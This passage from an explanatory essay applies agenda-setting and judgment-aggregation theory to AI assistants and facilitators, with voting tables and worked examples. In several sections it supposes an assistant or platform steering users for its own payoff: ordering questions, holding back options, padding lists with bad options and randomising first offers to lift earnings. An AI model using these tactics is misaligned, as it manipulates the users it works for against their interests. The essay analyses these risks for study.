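This gives the setter a reason to bundle issues. If a group is deciding one or two issues, the setter gains by adding a third, even one already settled the way the setter wants. A facilitator who suggests discussing the budget, the date and the venue together may be trying to save time, but the suggestion also makes the group easier to steer.

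The setter's task is even easier when the proposals divide money. Suppose three voters hold 100 units of money between them, and a setter with no vote wants all of it. Assume that voters accept a proposal when they would end up with the same amount either way (a token payment would also persuade them).

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 |
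| Result with one round | 33 | 33 | 0 | 34 |
| Result with two rounds | 0 | 33 | 0 | 67 |
| Result with three rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

With one round, the setter takes the largest share and the other two voters have no reason to object. With three rounds, Voters 1 and 3 can see at the start that they will get nothing even if they reject the first proposal, so they have no reason to protect Voter 2.

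A larger majority requirement slows the setter down. If a proposal needs *q* votes out of *n*, the setter needs *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. In a committee of nine, that means three rounds if a proposal needs five votes and nine rounds if it needs eight. If it needs all nine, every member has a veto and the setter is no longer guaranteed to get everything. The result also depends on voters breaking ties consistently. If they don't, the setter may fail to get everything, however many rounds there are.

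### Why deadlines help the setter

In all these examples, everybody knows which round is the last. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, works through the four-option example without a deadline, so that voting continues until the setter leaves the default alone or the voters reject a proposal.

If the default is W, the setter leaves it. If it is X, the setter proposes W and it passes. If it is Y, the setter would like to propose X, but the voters know that the setter would then replace X with W. A majority prefers Y to W, so it votes X down and Y stays. If the default is Z, the setter can therefore get Y but nothing better.

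With a deadline, the setter could offer X in the last round and voters could trust that it was final, but without one the setter can't credibly promise that. Ali and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of options without ties, extra rounds never hurt the setter as long as there is a last one, but an unlimited number is never better than a single round and is sometimes worse.

In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2008) found another reason why open-ended bargaining restrains a setter. Voters who can't make proposals have an incentive to protect each other's benefits, because doing so secures their own position in later bargaining. In the money example, Voter 1 would refuse to let the setter take Voter 3's share, because the setter would take Voter 1's share next.

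This protection is incomplete. Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, studied committees that stop when nobody can or will change the current default. They had in mind bodies like the EU's Council of Ministers, which makes more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote. The policies that survive in their model form a *weakly stable set*. No policy in the set can replace another, because no proposer and winning group of voters would both prefer the change. For every policy outside the set, there is one inside that some proposer and winning group like at least as much. In the four-option example, the set is W and Y. But they also found a case in which a winning group votes for a change and all its members end up worse off than at the start.

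A setter can therefore gain power by creating a deadline if there isn't one already. Ali and colleagues suggest that a politician might do this by manufacturing a crisis, or by tying an issue to something with a real deadline, such as raising the debt ceiling. The deadline doesn't have to be known from the start. When there is money to divide and a proposal needs no more than a two-thirds majority to pass, three rounds' notice is enough.

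A chat with an assistant usually has no last round because the user can reopen the question later, whereas everyone in a facilitated meeting with a set end time knows there will be one.

### One user instead of a committee

Like the setter in these models, an assistant adapts to each reply, but it usually faces one person. Ali and colleagues assume more than one voter, and that assumption is crucial. A single user can veto every proposal, and if their ranking is also consistent, the assistant has no cycle to exploit.

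Extra rounds gain the assistant nothing when it faces a single user with consistent preferences. Suppose the user wants 50 and has a default of 20, and the assistant wants as much as possible. In one round, the assistant can get 80. If there is another round, the default is now 80, and the user will accept only amounts between 20 and 80, none of which the assistant prefers. The same is true of any consistent ranking, because anything the user prefers to the first accepted proposal, they also prefer to the original default. If the assistant wanted it more, it could have proposed it in the first round. So a hundred rounds with one consistent user gain the assistant no more than Romer and Rosenthal's single offer, whether or not the user looks ahead. The user also never ends up with something they like less than the original default.

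This assumes that the assistant knows what the user wants. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the other person wants and can keep making offers until that person accepts.

Suppose an assistant wants to sell 100 units of insurance cover. A modest buyer wants 40 units but would take up to 80 rather than have none. A keen buyer wants 75 and would take 100. The assistant can't tell which buyer it has, so a patient keen buyer can take away most of its power by hiding how much cover they want. If the assistant starts at 100, the keen buyer can refuse and wait. The assistant will then conclude that it is probably dealing with a modest buyer and come down to 80, which is much closer to the 75 the keen buyer wants.

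But the assistant can also start low, by offering slightly less than 50, a tactic called *leapfrogging*. The modest buyer accepts because they expect every later offer to be 100. The keen buyer refuses and waits for 100, which is slightly closer to 75 than the first offer is. Since only a keen buyer refuses, the assistant can then hold out for 100 and get it. If more than 60% of buyers are keen, the assistant sells more on average this way than by selling everyone 80 units.

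Both patterns can be equilibria, in which each side responds sensibly to what it expects from the other, and the theory doesn't determine which will occur. Private information does seem to protect the user to some extent. An assistant that already knew the buyer from months of conversation could offer 80 to the modest one and 100 to the keen one.

### A person who decides like a committee

So far, the user has had a consistent ranking. The mathematician Kenneth May doubted that people always do. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. He ranked the partners on three attributes:

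| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A | B | C |
| Beauty | B | C | A |
| Wealth | C | A | B |

This is the majority cycle from the first section, with attributes in place of voters, so anyone who only counts attributes will have circular preferences. Seventeen students (27%) did.

All 17 students who produced cycles did so in the direction that counting predicts, which is good evidence that some people choose this way. The percentage alone is weak evidence, because a student who tossed a coin for every choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, though equally often in either direction. However, May designed the options to produce cycles, the choices were hypothetical, and 45 of the students still chose consistently.

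Such cycles are much more common with some options than with others. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed pairs of lotteries that they expected to produce cycles, and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. In other lottery experiments, hardly anybody cycled systematically.

The order of comparisons matters for a user who picks whichever option is better on more attributes, just as it does for a committee. Suppose three laptops are each best on one of price, weight and battery life, and their rankings form the same circular pattern. An assistant that asks the user to compare two laptops and then introduces the third can determine the winner by choosing which laptop to hold back. It could even keep offering the laptop that beats the user's current choice, charging a little extra for each switch.

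The students never saw all three partners together. A user who sees all three laptops at once will notice that each is best on one attribute and will have to decide how much each attribute matters to them, which gives them a consistent ranking again.

### Where real conversations differ

The strongest results assume that everybody knows everybody else's preferences, and Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) list this assumption in their slides. Voters need to know the setter's preferences to work out what the setter will propose next. But somebody using a shopping assistant rarely knows whether it earns more from one product than another, and may not be able to tell whether it favours anything.

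The setter also has to be the only one who can make proposals. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the official's power comes entirely from this monopoly. But an assistant's user can suggest a restaurant of their own, ask a friend, or open a second assistant, and the more often users do so, the weaker the assistant's monopoly is. It is probably strongest when the user knows too little about a subject to suggest anything.

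Unlike the setters in these models, an assistant often asks a question instead of making a proposal. The answer to "Do you want meat or fish?" rules out a whole group of restaurants, whereas a vote on a proposal compares one restaurant with a default. Saying "fish" also doesn't mean that the user prefers every fish restaurant to every steakhouse. The models also assume that preferences stay the same across rounds, but people often talk to an assistant because they don't yet know what they want, and they may change their minds as they learn about the options.

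An AI facilitator running a group decision fits the models much better. It works with several people, may have asked each of them for a full ranking, and can draft a new proposal after every vote, and the meeting has an end. The participants probably know less about each other's rankings than the facilitator does, so they will find it harder to look ahead. In the four-option example, that would make no difference, because Y, X and W would still pass one after another.

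## How the order of propositions changes what a person or group accepts

An assistant gains nothing by making repeated proposals to a user who ranks the options consistently. But assistants also ask people what they believe and value, and the answers to these questions are logically linked. Someone who agrees that a holiday must be cheap, and that a cheap holiday means travelling in November, has more or less agreed to travel in November. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (Christian List, 2002) analyses what can happen when a person or group considers linked propositions one at a time.

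### One person, two conclusions

For each proposition, the person in the model has an *initial disposition*, the verdict they would give if they considered it alone. The *decision path* is the order in which the propositions come up. At each step, the person follows the *priority-to-the-past rule*. If the propositions they have already accepted imply the new one or its negation, they accept whichever is implied, even against their initial disposition. Otherwise, they go with their initial disposition. Earlier decisions always stand under this rule, and the person never ends up contradicting themselves.

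List's example is about compulsory national service. Suppose somebody is inclined to accept each of these propositions when considering it alone:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, national service is not justifiable.
- National service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, national service is justifiable.
- National service is justifiable.

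Here are two paths through the same five propositions.

| Step | Starting with freedom | Starting with crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Young people should be free: accepts | Service reduces crime: accepts |
| 2 | If they should be free, service is not justifiable: accepts | If it reduces crime, service is justifiable: accepts |
| 3 | Service is justifiable: **rejects** | Service is justifiable: accepts |
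| 4 | Service reduces crime: accepts | If young people should be free, service is not justifiable: accepts |
| 5 | If it reduces crime, service is justifiable: **rejects** | Young people should be free: **rejects** |

The verdicts in bold go against the person's initial disposition. On the freedom path, the person concludes that national service is wrong, but on the crime path they conclude that it is right, and then have to deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives. Every inference on both paths is valid, and nobody has told the person anything new.

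The order changed the result for the voters in a majority cycle without changing their opinions. This person's opinions do change, although nobody argued for the new ones, so the case falls somewhere between what Riker called heresthetic and rhetoric.

List proved that considering propositions in two different orders can lead a person to contradictory verdicts on a proposition if and only if some of the propositions they are initially inclined to accept imply it and others imply its negation. The agenda setter then only has to decide which of these two groups comes first. If everything the person is initially inclined to accept could be true at once, then so could everything they accept in any order, so no two orders can lead to contradictory verdicts.

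Order can still have a milder effect on a person with consistent views. Suppose a traveller believes that the train takes nine hours and that they should fly if it takes more than six, but has never put the two together. If an assistant first asks "Do you want to fly?", the traveller may give no clear answer, but if it asks this last, they say yes. The two outcomes differ without contradicting each other, which List calls *weak* path dependence. It occurs when a person's initial dispositions are consistent but don't include everything they imply.

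### Inconsistencies that people don't notice

A sensible person can hold inconsistent views about national service. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, explain how by separating explicit from implicit inconsistency. A person is explicitly inconsistent if they are inclined to accept both a proposition and its negation, which is fairly easy to spot. The person in the example never does this. Their inconsistency is implicit and appears only when they combine the premise about freedom with its conditional and see that the conclusion contradicts the one about crime.

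A set of views is *deductively closed* if it contains everything it implies. People's views rarely are, because checking takes so much work. Twenty propositions form more than a million combinations, any of which might imply something the person would reject. List proved that if someone has a view on every proposition and is never explicitly inconsistent, considering the propositions in different orders can lead to contradictory outcomes exactly when they have failed to draw out an implication of their views. He treats how often real people miss such implications as an open empirical question.

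Gold and List use the same idea to explain *framing effects*, in which rewording a decision changes what people choose. Their main example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the descriptions were about lives saved, 72% of participants chose the certain programme. When the descriptions were about deaths, 78% of a different group chose the gamble.

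On this account, people are inclined to accept both that we shouldn't risk saving nobody when we can save some people for certain, and that we shouldn't condemn some people to certain death when there is a chance that nobody will die. For these programmes, the two principles give opposite answers. Describing the programmes in terms of lives saved brings the first principle to mind, and people use it to choose without considering anything else.

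A framing effect therefore requires both a logical and an empirical condition. The logical condition is that two decision paths lead to opposite verdicts, which requires an implicit inconsistency. The empirical condition is that two ways of presenting the problem lead the person to follow those paths. The logical condition alone isn't enough, because there may be paths that nobody would follow. For example, one might doubt that people would reject a factual claim because it clashes with a moral principle they accepted earlier, though Gold and List don't rule this out.

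Experiments with bets provide some evidence for the empirical condition. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with an 80% chance of winning $2 and another with a 20% chance of winning $9. The possible losses were small, and both bets were worth $1.40 on average. People tended to prefer playing the safer bet but to ask a higher price for the riskier one. In a casino, 81% of those who chose the safer bet asked more for the riskier one. Schkade and Johnson later recorded what participants looked at, and found that those who reversed their preferences spent more of their time on the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing, which suggests that the task directed their attention.

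This fits the model but is a weak test of it. Gold and List chose the principles knowing the results, and prospect theory explains the disease experiment without propositions, by assuming that people avoid risk when they see a gain and seek it when they see a loss. Any change in order also came from a change in wording, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Survey experiments that change only the order of the questions are a better test.

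The model gives users a reason to watch for an assistant that asks about two advantages of a plan and then says "Shall I go ahead?", because the questions stop before the user has considered any drawbacks.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

An individual can in principle think harder to keep the order of propositions from changing what they accept. This often doesn't work for a group, because its verdicts may be inconsistent even when every member's are consistent.

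The best-known case is the *doctrinal paradox*, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in how courts reach decisions. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) illustrates it with three judges who must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it, and for the defendant otherwise.

| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Rule for the plaintiff? |
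|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 2 thinks there was no contract, but that the defendant would have breached it if there had been one. If the court votes on the contract and the breach first, its answers commit it to ruling for the plaintiff. If it votes on the verdict first, the defendant wins. To stay consistent, the court must then deny whichever of the contract and the breach it considers last.

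The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that this could happen to any group that votes on linked questions, and he renamed it the *discursive dilemma* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012). In an example List adapts from Pettit, three members of a government are deciding whether to increase spending on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They all agree that they can afford any two of the increases without raising taxes, but not all three.

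| | More for education? | More for health care? | More for defence? | Raise taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member wants two spending increases and no tax rise, which is consistent. Suppose the government votes on taxes in January and rejects a rise. It approves more money for education in February and for health care in March. In April, two of the three members want more for defence, but the government can no longer afford it, so it has to say no.

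If taxes come last, all three spending increases pass by two votes to one. The government must then raise taxes, although every member opposes it.

The order of the spending votes matters too, because if the tax vote comes first, whichever spending increase is voted on last will fail. Someone who controls only the order can therefore choose among four packages: any two spending increases without a tax rise, or all three with one.

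The court could overrule a majority but never a unanimous view. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, explain why the government can overrule even a unanimous view. Any two majorities share at least one member. So if two majority decisions together imply a conclusion, somebody voted for both and, being consistent, also accepts the conclusion. In the court, this was Judge 3. But three majorities need not share a member, and nobody in the government wanted all three increases.

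Their general result depends on the size of the smallest conflicting combinations of answers, those where dropping any one answer removes the conflict. In the budget, yes to each of the three increases and no to taxes form such a combination of four answers. If every such combination has at most three answers, no order can overrule a unanimous view. If every one has only two, as when one project rules out another, the order has no effect.

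When a group is ranking options, a facilitator can choose an order that always respects unanimity by comparing one option with all the others, then a second with all those that remain, and so on. But when a group is dividing a fixed budget among four or more claimants by voting on minimum amounts for each, Nehring and colleagues proved that no order respects unanimity for every set of views the members might hold.

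### Why a better voting rule won't solve the problem

Perhaps majority voting is to blame. List considers every rule that takes the members' views on a proposition and turns them into a group verdict on it, using the same method for each proposition. He proved that no such rule can guarantee that order never matters if it also meets three conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, provided each member is consistent and has a view on everything.
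- It gives every member equal weight.
- The group reaches a verdict on every proposition.

The three judges are enough to show why. Two judges believe there was a contract, two believe there was a breach, and two deny that there were both. A rule that only counts heads must treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the group has to say that there was no contract and no breach, and also that there were both. Either way its views are inconsistent, so different paths can lead it to opposite conclusions. (With other views, the same group may be perfectly consistent. The theorem rules out a guarantee, and does not imply that order always matters.)

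Path dependence gives power to the agenda setter, but also to members who look ahead. Suppose the government votes on taxes, education, health care and defence in that order, and Member 3 wants more spending on both health and defence but cares most about defence. If Member 3 votes for the health increase, it passes and the defence increase fails. If Member 3 votes against the health increase, only Member 1 supports it, so it fails and leaves room for defence. Fixing the order in advance would stop a setter from choosing it to suit themselves, but Member 3 could still vote strategically.

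When taxes come last, any member can prevent the tax rise by voting against one of the spending increases they want, but each would probably prefer that another member do so.

List proved that if the order of propositions makes no difference to the outcome, and extra support can never turn a yes into a no, then no member can do better by misreporting their views.

### Ways out for groups, and what they cost

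A group that wants this protection has to give up one of the three conditions. It could stop requiring a verdict on every proposition and accept only what all its members accept. The order would then have no effect, but the government would agree only that it shouldn't raise taxes and that three spending increases would require it to raise them. It would decide nothing about spending, and any member could block any proposition.

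Requiring a large enough supermajority also prevents contradictory outcomes. If there are *m* separate yes-or-no issues, the group should accept a proposition only when more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of its members support it. Fewer than one in *m* members then disagree with each accepted proposition, so even if the dissenters are different people every time, at least one member agrees with everything the group has accepted. Because that member's views are consistent, the accepted propositions are too.

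The government has five issues, counting the link between spending and taxes, so it would need more than 80% of the vote to accept a proposition. With three members, that again means unanimity. A ten-member government would need nine votes, and order could still have its milder effect. Suppose each of the three spending increases has one opponent, a different member each time, so each passes with nine votes. The seven members who support all three also accept a tax rise, but they are too few to pass it. The government therefore reaches no verdict on taxes if they come up first, but if they come up last, its earlier decisions have already committed it to raising them.

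A simpler option is to drop equal weight and have the group adopt one member's views on everything. The group is then consistent as long as that member is, but nobody else's views count.

The most attractive way to avoid this problem works when the members' views line up along one dimension, which List calls *unidimensional alignment*. The members can then be arranged from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. In his five-member example, two members want all three spending increases and the tax rise, one wants more for education and health care, one wants more only for education, and one wants no increases. With an odd number of members, the majority agrees with the middle member on every proposition, so the majority's judgments are consistent because the middle member's are.

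The three-member government can't be arranged like this, because whoever is in the middle opposes a spending increase that the other two want.

People can disagree strongly about how much to spend and still be aligned, as long as they all see that as the whole dispute. But a group can guarantee alignment only by forbidding some opinions. Otherwise, alignment depends on members' views happening to line up or on discussion bringing them into line. A new question can also break the alignment if people who disagree about everything else agree on that one.

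### Adding, removing and rewording propositions

So far, the setter has had a fixed list of propositions. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) shows how much a setter can do by changing the list. For example, the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. The chair therefore replaces that question with two others.

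| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (removed) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will the economy grow? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The board's two answers imply that prices will rise. The order of the new questions doesn't matter here, because the board would give the same answers in either order. The government's agenda setter could do something similar by leaving out the tax question. The members would approve all three spending increases and find out later that they had committed themselves to a tax rise none of them wanted.

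In both cases, a member could stop the manipulation by asking for a vote on the missing question, if they noticed it was missing and had the right to add it.

Rewording the questions can also change the result. Suppose five colleagues are planning a party. One wants it outdoors with music, two want it outdoors without music, and two want it indoors with music. If they vote on "outdoors" and "music" separately, each wins by three votes to two, so they get an outdoor party with music. If they instead vote yes or no on each of the four possible combinations, all four lose, and the outdoor party with music gets only one vote. Dietrich calls such agendas *equivalent* because a consistent set of answers to either one settles the same questions.

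He asks what a group would need to protect itself, and distinguishes three levels of protection. Under *basic* protection, the verdict on a question never depends on what else is on the agenda. For many agendas, including any ranking of three or more options, only a dictatorship achieves this, assuming the group adopts its members' views when they agree on everything. *Full* protection also covers the implications of the group's answers. With more than one real issue, full protection is possible only if one member dictates the outcome or the outcome is the same whatever anybody thinks.

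*Focal* protection, which is more modest, prevents a setter from reversing a conclusion that every member shares, even if nobody asks about it directly. A group can have this without a dictator if it always adopts one member's complete set of judgments, though not necessarily the same member's each time. The government would then pick one of its members' three budgets, all of which avoid the tax rise. But combining focal with basic protection requires a dictator for almost every agenda.

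Majority voting gives both basic and focal protection on some agendas. If a committee is deciding only whether prices will rise by at most 1%, at most 2% or at most 3%, a yes to one question implies a yes to the next. The members' views therefore line up along one dimension, and each majority answer stays the same if the setter adds or removes another question of this kind. But majority voting still doesn't give full protection. Suppose three members expect rises of 0.5%, 1.5% and 2.5%. Their majority answers imply a rise of between 1% and 2%, but if the setter asks about that range directly, two of the three say no.

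These theorems concern a setter's opportunities to influence what a group accepts, not how often a setter would know enough about the members' views to use them. They also assume that the agenda doesn't change the members' own judgments, so a setter whose questions change people's minds has further opportunities that the theorems don't cover.

### When do earlier answers bind?

All of List's results about order assume that earlier decisions stand. He mentions the opposite policy, a *priority-to-the-present rule*, under which people keep their initial disposition on the new proposition and revise something they accepted before.

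Under this rule, the person on the crime path would still accept, at the last step, that young people should be free to plan their own lives. They would then have to give up another claim, but the rule doesn't determine which. They could keep supporting national service by dropping the claim that freedom rules it out, or turn against it by dropping the claim that reducing crime justifies it.

The government has the same difficulty. If the question of taxes comes last, it can refuse to raise them, but must then cancel one of the spending increases. This is an improvement because it respects the one thing everybody agrees on. But a facilitator who asks "Should we drop the defence increase, then?" is setting the agenda again. Revising earlier answers moves the advantage from the early questions to the late ones and creates a new decision about what to retract. It would be fairer to show people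 all the conflicting answers at once and ask which one they want to give up.

The priority-to-the-past rule is plausible in some settings. Courts have to follow precedent, a government that breaks a promise on taxes may lose credibility, and reversing a decision may cost too much. List adds that the order sometimes reflects which propositions are more basic. When a court settles the facts before the verdict, for example, giving priority to earlier answers means reasoning from premises to conclusions.

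An ordinary chat with an assistant has few of these features. A user who said "somewhere cheap" can freely take it back two messages later. The answer becomes binding if the assistant acts on it, say by booking a non-refundable flight. It can also bind without the user realising, if the assistant uses it to rule out expensive hotels and never mentions them again. The user also has to notice a conflict before either rule can apply. A user who has forgotten an early answer may give an incompatible one, and the assistant then has to decide which to follow. In a group, people have often answered in front of others, which probably makes their answers harder to retract.

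New information gives people a good reason to revise their views, but its timing can also matter. *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2024) compares a group whose members revise their views before voting with one that votes first and then revises the collective result. In its example, three people consider three propositions: atmospheric carbon dioxide is above 407 parts per million; if it is, the Arctic ice shield will melt by 2050; and the ice shield will melt by 2050. All three at first believe that the carbon dioxide level is lower, then learn that it is above 407.

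| | If it's above 407, will the ice melt? | Will the ice melt? (before learning) | Will the ice melt? (after learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Only Member 2 has a reason to change their mind about the ice, and that change reverses the majority. But if the group has already voted, its collective position is that the ice won't melt and that a level above 407 wouldn't make it melt. Learning the level gives the group no reason to revise that position. A facilitator who has the figure can therefore influence the group's conclusion by choosing whether to share it before or after the vote.

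Dietrich and List proved that no voting rule with the usual democratic properties avoids this for every set of linked propositions, if views are revised in a reasonable way. A group can avoid it by voting only on the premises, deriving everything else from them, and revising its views in the same way. The court would then rule for the plaintiff even though two of its three judges think the defendant should win.

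## Questions that narrow down the options

Answering a question such as "Meat or fish?" removes many options at once, so a person's final choice can depend on how the questions divide the options. Psychologists and marketing researchers studied this long before AI assistants existed, because shops and sales staff also divide options into groups.

### Choosing by elimination

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people choose among many products using *elimination by aspects*. A shopper picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and drops every product that lacks it. The shopper repeats this with other features until one product is left.

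In 1979, Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a more orderly version, the *preference tree*, in which products divide into branches that share no features. Cars might divide into Japanese and American, the Japanese cars into Hondas and Toyotas, and the Hondas into Civics and Accords. A Honda built in America would not fit this tree, because it would share features with both the Japanese and American branches. The shopper works down from the top, and the chance of taking a branch is proportional to the total weight of the features on it. Tversky and Sattath found that this model described people's choices among celebrities, political parties, academic disciplines and shades of grey.

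In both models, the shopper sets the order of elimination. Hauser, in *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (1986), asked what happens when somebody else imposes it. Suppose a shopper is choosing among four televisions: a colour console, a colour portable, a black-and-white console and a black-and-white portable. One set of weights that Hauser uses is 0.499 for colour, 0.001 for black and white, 0.251 for console and 0.249 for portable. This shopper strongly prefers colour but has almost no preference between a console and a portable. When nobody imposes an order, they buy the black-and-white portable once in a thousand times.

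Now a salesperson pairs the colour console with the black-and-white portable, pairs the other two sets with each other, and asks the shopper to choose a pair first. The chance that the shopper buys the black-and-white portable rises to one in eight.

A shopper who chooses alone and starts with "portable" still has two sets to choose from, and nearly always takes the colour one. The only portable in the salesperson's pair is black and white, so a shopper who starts with "portable" there ends up with that set. Hauser proved that pairing the weakest of four such products with the strongest always helps the weakest and hurts the strongest, whatever the exact weights.

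If the salesperson had asked "Console or portable?" or "Colour or black and white?", the chances would have stayed the same. Hauser shows that, for shoppers who eliminate by aspects, there are only two cases in which an imposed order from broad groups to single products leaves their choices unchanged whatever the weights. Either the products form a preference tree and the questions follow its branches, or the products form a complete grid of features and each question is about one of those features. Asking about one feature at a time can therefore change the choice unless every combination of features is on sale, and usually some are missing.

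Hauser also shows that an imposed order can make people choose something plainly worse. In his example, one tour company offers two trips to Japan, one of them with free drinks on the plane. A second company offers the same flight to Japan without the drinks, or a trip to Hong Kong. A customer who sees all four trips together never picks the second company's Japan trip, because an otherwise identical trip includes drinks. But a customer who has to choose a company first may pick the second one for its variety and then decide on Japan. With weights that Hauser chose to make the effect large, this happens 93% of the time. If the second company dropped Hong Kong, nobody would book its Japan trip. He thinks the customer may be acting sensibly, since being able to choose the country later can be worth more than a few drinks.

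These results are about models, and Hauser ran no experiments to check them. Kahn, Moore and Glazer (1987), in *Experiments in Constrained Choice*, tested how people choose under imposed constraints, and their results contradicted preference trees. In *The Influence of External Constraints on Brand Choice* (1991), the same researchers improved the predictions by allowing for a bias against any option that stands alone opposite a group.

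Hauser hypothesized that people narrow down from broad groups mainly when they know little about the options. A tourist might pick a price range and then a cuisine, while a local compares a few favourite restaurants directly. If Hauser is right, the people most susceptible to the order in which someone else asks the questions are also the most likely to ask an assistant for help.

### An assistant with aims of its own

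In Banchio and colleagues' model, each question divides the options into groups. The user learns only each group's average and picks the group with the highest one. The next question divides that group, and the conversation ends when the user picks a group with only one option. The platform, meaning the assistant and the company that runs it, earns a different amount from each option. It knows these amounts but not what the user likes.

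| Option | Value to the user | Payoff to the platform |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 |

The user would be happiest with C. But if the assistant first asks "B or something else?", the user compares B's value of 6 with the average of the other three options, 5.33, and chooses B.

Suppose the assistant offers D first instead. The user compares 1 with 7 and refuses. The assistant then offers B, but the user now compares 6 with 7.5, the average of A and C, and refuses again. When the assistant offers A, the user chooses C. The user would have accepted B if it had been offered first, but turning down D raised the average of the remaining options.

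The platform can get a user to choose an option if, and only if, the user values it at least as highly as the average of the whole list, which is 5.5 here. The best group in any question is at least as good, on average, as the options it came from, so the average value of the remaining options never falls during the conversation, and the final choice can't be worse than the starting average. Any option at or above the list's average also matches or beats the average of the others, so the user will accept it if the assistant offers it first (ties go in the platform's favour). The platform therefore can't get this user to choose A, whatever the assistant asks. It can get the user to choose either B or C, and if it knew this user's values, it would offer B immediately.

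How much this protects the user depends on what else is on the list. If somebody added two options worth nothing to the user, the average would fall to 3.67, and the user would accept A as a first offer. Adding bad options to a list makes it easier to get users to accept mediocre ones, even if nobody ever chooses the bad ones.

Banchio and colleagues also prove that the user never has reason to regret an earlier answer, because after each choice the next question includes a group whose average is at least as high as that of any group the user has turned down. The guarantee only concerns averages. The user who took B knows that it beat the average of everything else, but cannot find out that they missed a 10.

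### Why predictable questions can fail the platform

Banchio and colleagues assume that the platform doesn't know even roughly what most users like, so they judge its policy by the worst case. For each possible user, they calculate the policy's earnings as a share of what a platform that knew the user's values would earn. The policy's *guarantee* is the lowest of these shares.

The hardest users for the platform are those who strongly favour D, its least profitable option, and like one other option a little. Suppose a user values D at 7, B at 3, and A and C at 0. The user will accept B only if the assistant offers it first, when its value of 3 is higher than the other options' average of 2.33. If the assistant offers A first, the user refuses, and the average of the remaining options rises to 3.33. The user would then refuse B too and end up with D, so the platform earns 1 instead of 8. A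 broader first question, such as "A or B, or C or D?", also leads to D.

A platform that always asks the same first question will fail with some user like this. Its best fixed policy is to offer A first every time, which guarantees only an eighth of what it could have earned. In general, the share a fixed policy can guarantee is at most the lowest payoff divided by the second highest, which may be close to zero. In his essay for Bocconi University, Banchio compares such a policy to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. This persuades some customers, but others ignore the recommendation and choose for themselves.

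The platform does better by choosing the first offer at random. Suppose it offers an option first with probability *p*, and earns π from that option and 1 from D. From a user who strongly favours D but likes this option a little, it expects to earn *p*π + (1 − *p*). Dividing by π gives this as a share of the most it could earn from that user. The optimal policy sets the probabilities so that this share is the same for every option it might offer first. With payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 1 for A, B, C and D, the platform offers A first with probability 0.38, B with 0.36 and C with 0.26. It never offers D first, because users who want D will reach it anyway.

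| The user's second favourite, after D | Most the platform could earn | Earnings if A always comes first | Average earnings with a random first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 (100%) | 4.4 (44%) |
| B | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 3.5 (44%) |
| C | 4 | 1 (25%) | 1.8 (44%) |

With *n* options, the optimal random policy always guarantees more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the possible earnings. That bound is a third with the four options here and about 5% with 20. The guarantee comes close to the bound when one option earns the platform almost nothing and the others all earn it about the same large amount, because the platform can then only guess which of the others to offer first.

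The question "This one, or something else?" gives as good a guarantee as any other kind of question. Banchio and colleagues suggest this may explain why recommendations are so common. There are astronomically many ways to divide up a long list, and the platform can ignore nearly all of them.

The guarantee depends only on the first offer, but to do as well as possible after a refusal, a platform should draw again from the remaining options. The original user, who values C at 10 and B at 6, refuses if the first offer is A. The assistant then offers B with probability 0.54 and C with probability 0.46, and the guarantee for the rest of the conversation rises to 0.60. Over the whole conversation, this user ends up with B 57% of the time and C 43%.

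The case for randomness rests on the platform's ignorance. A company with records of millions of conversations would know roughly how common each kind of user is, and if it wanted the highest average profit, some fixed policy would do at least as well as any random one. Banchio's essay draws a wider lesson, that the fragility of predictable algorithms has implications for the call for full algorithmic transparency. The model gives little reason to worry about this. Its guarantee holds for every possible user, including one picked by an opponent who knows the probabilities, so a platform could publish them at no cost to the guarantee. (The randomness here protects the platform's earnings. Randomising the order of options to protect users is a separate idea.)

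### Users who can leave, and options they never see

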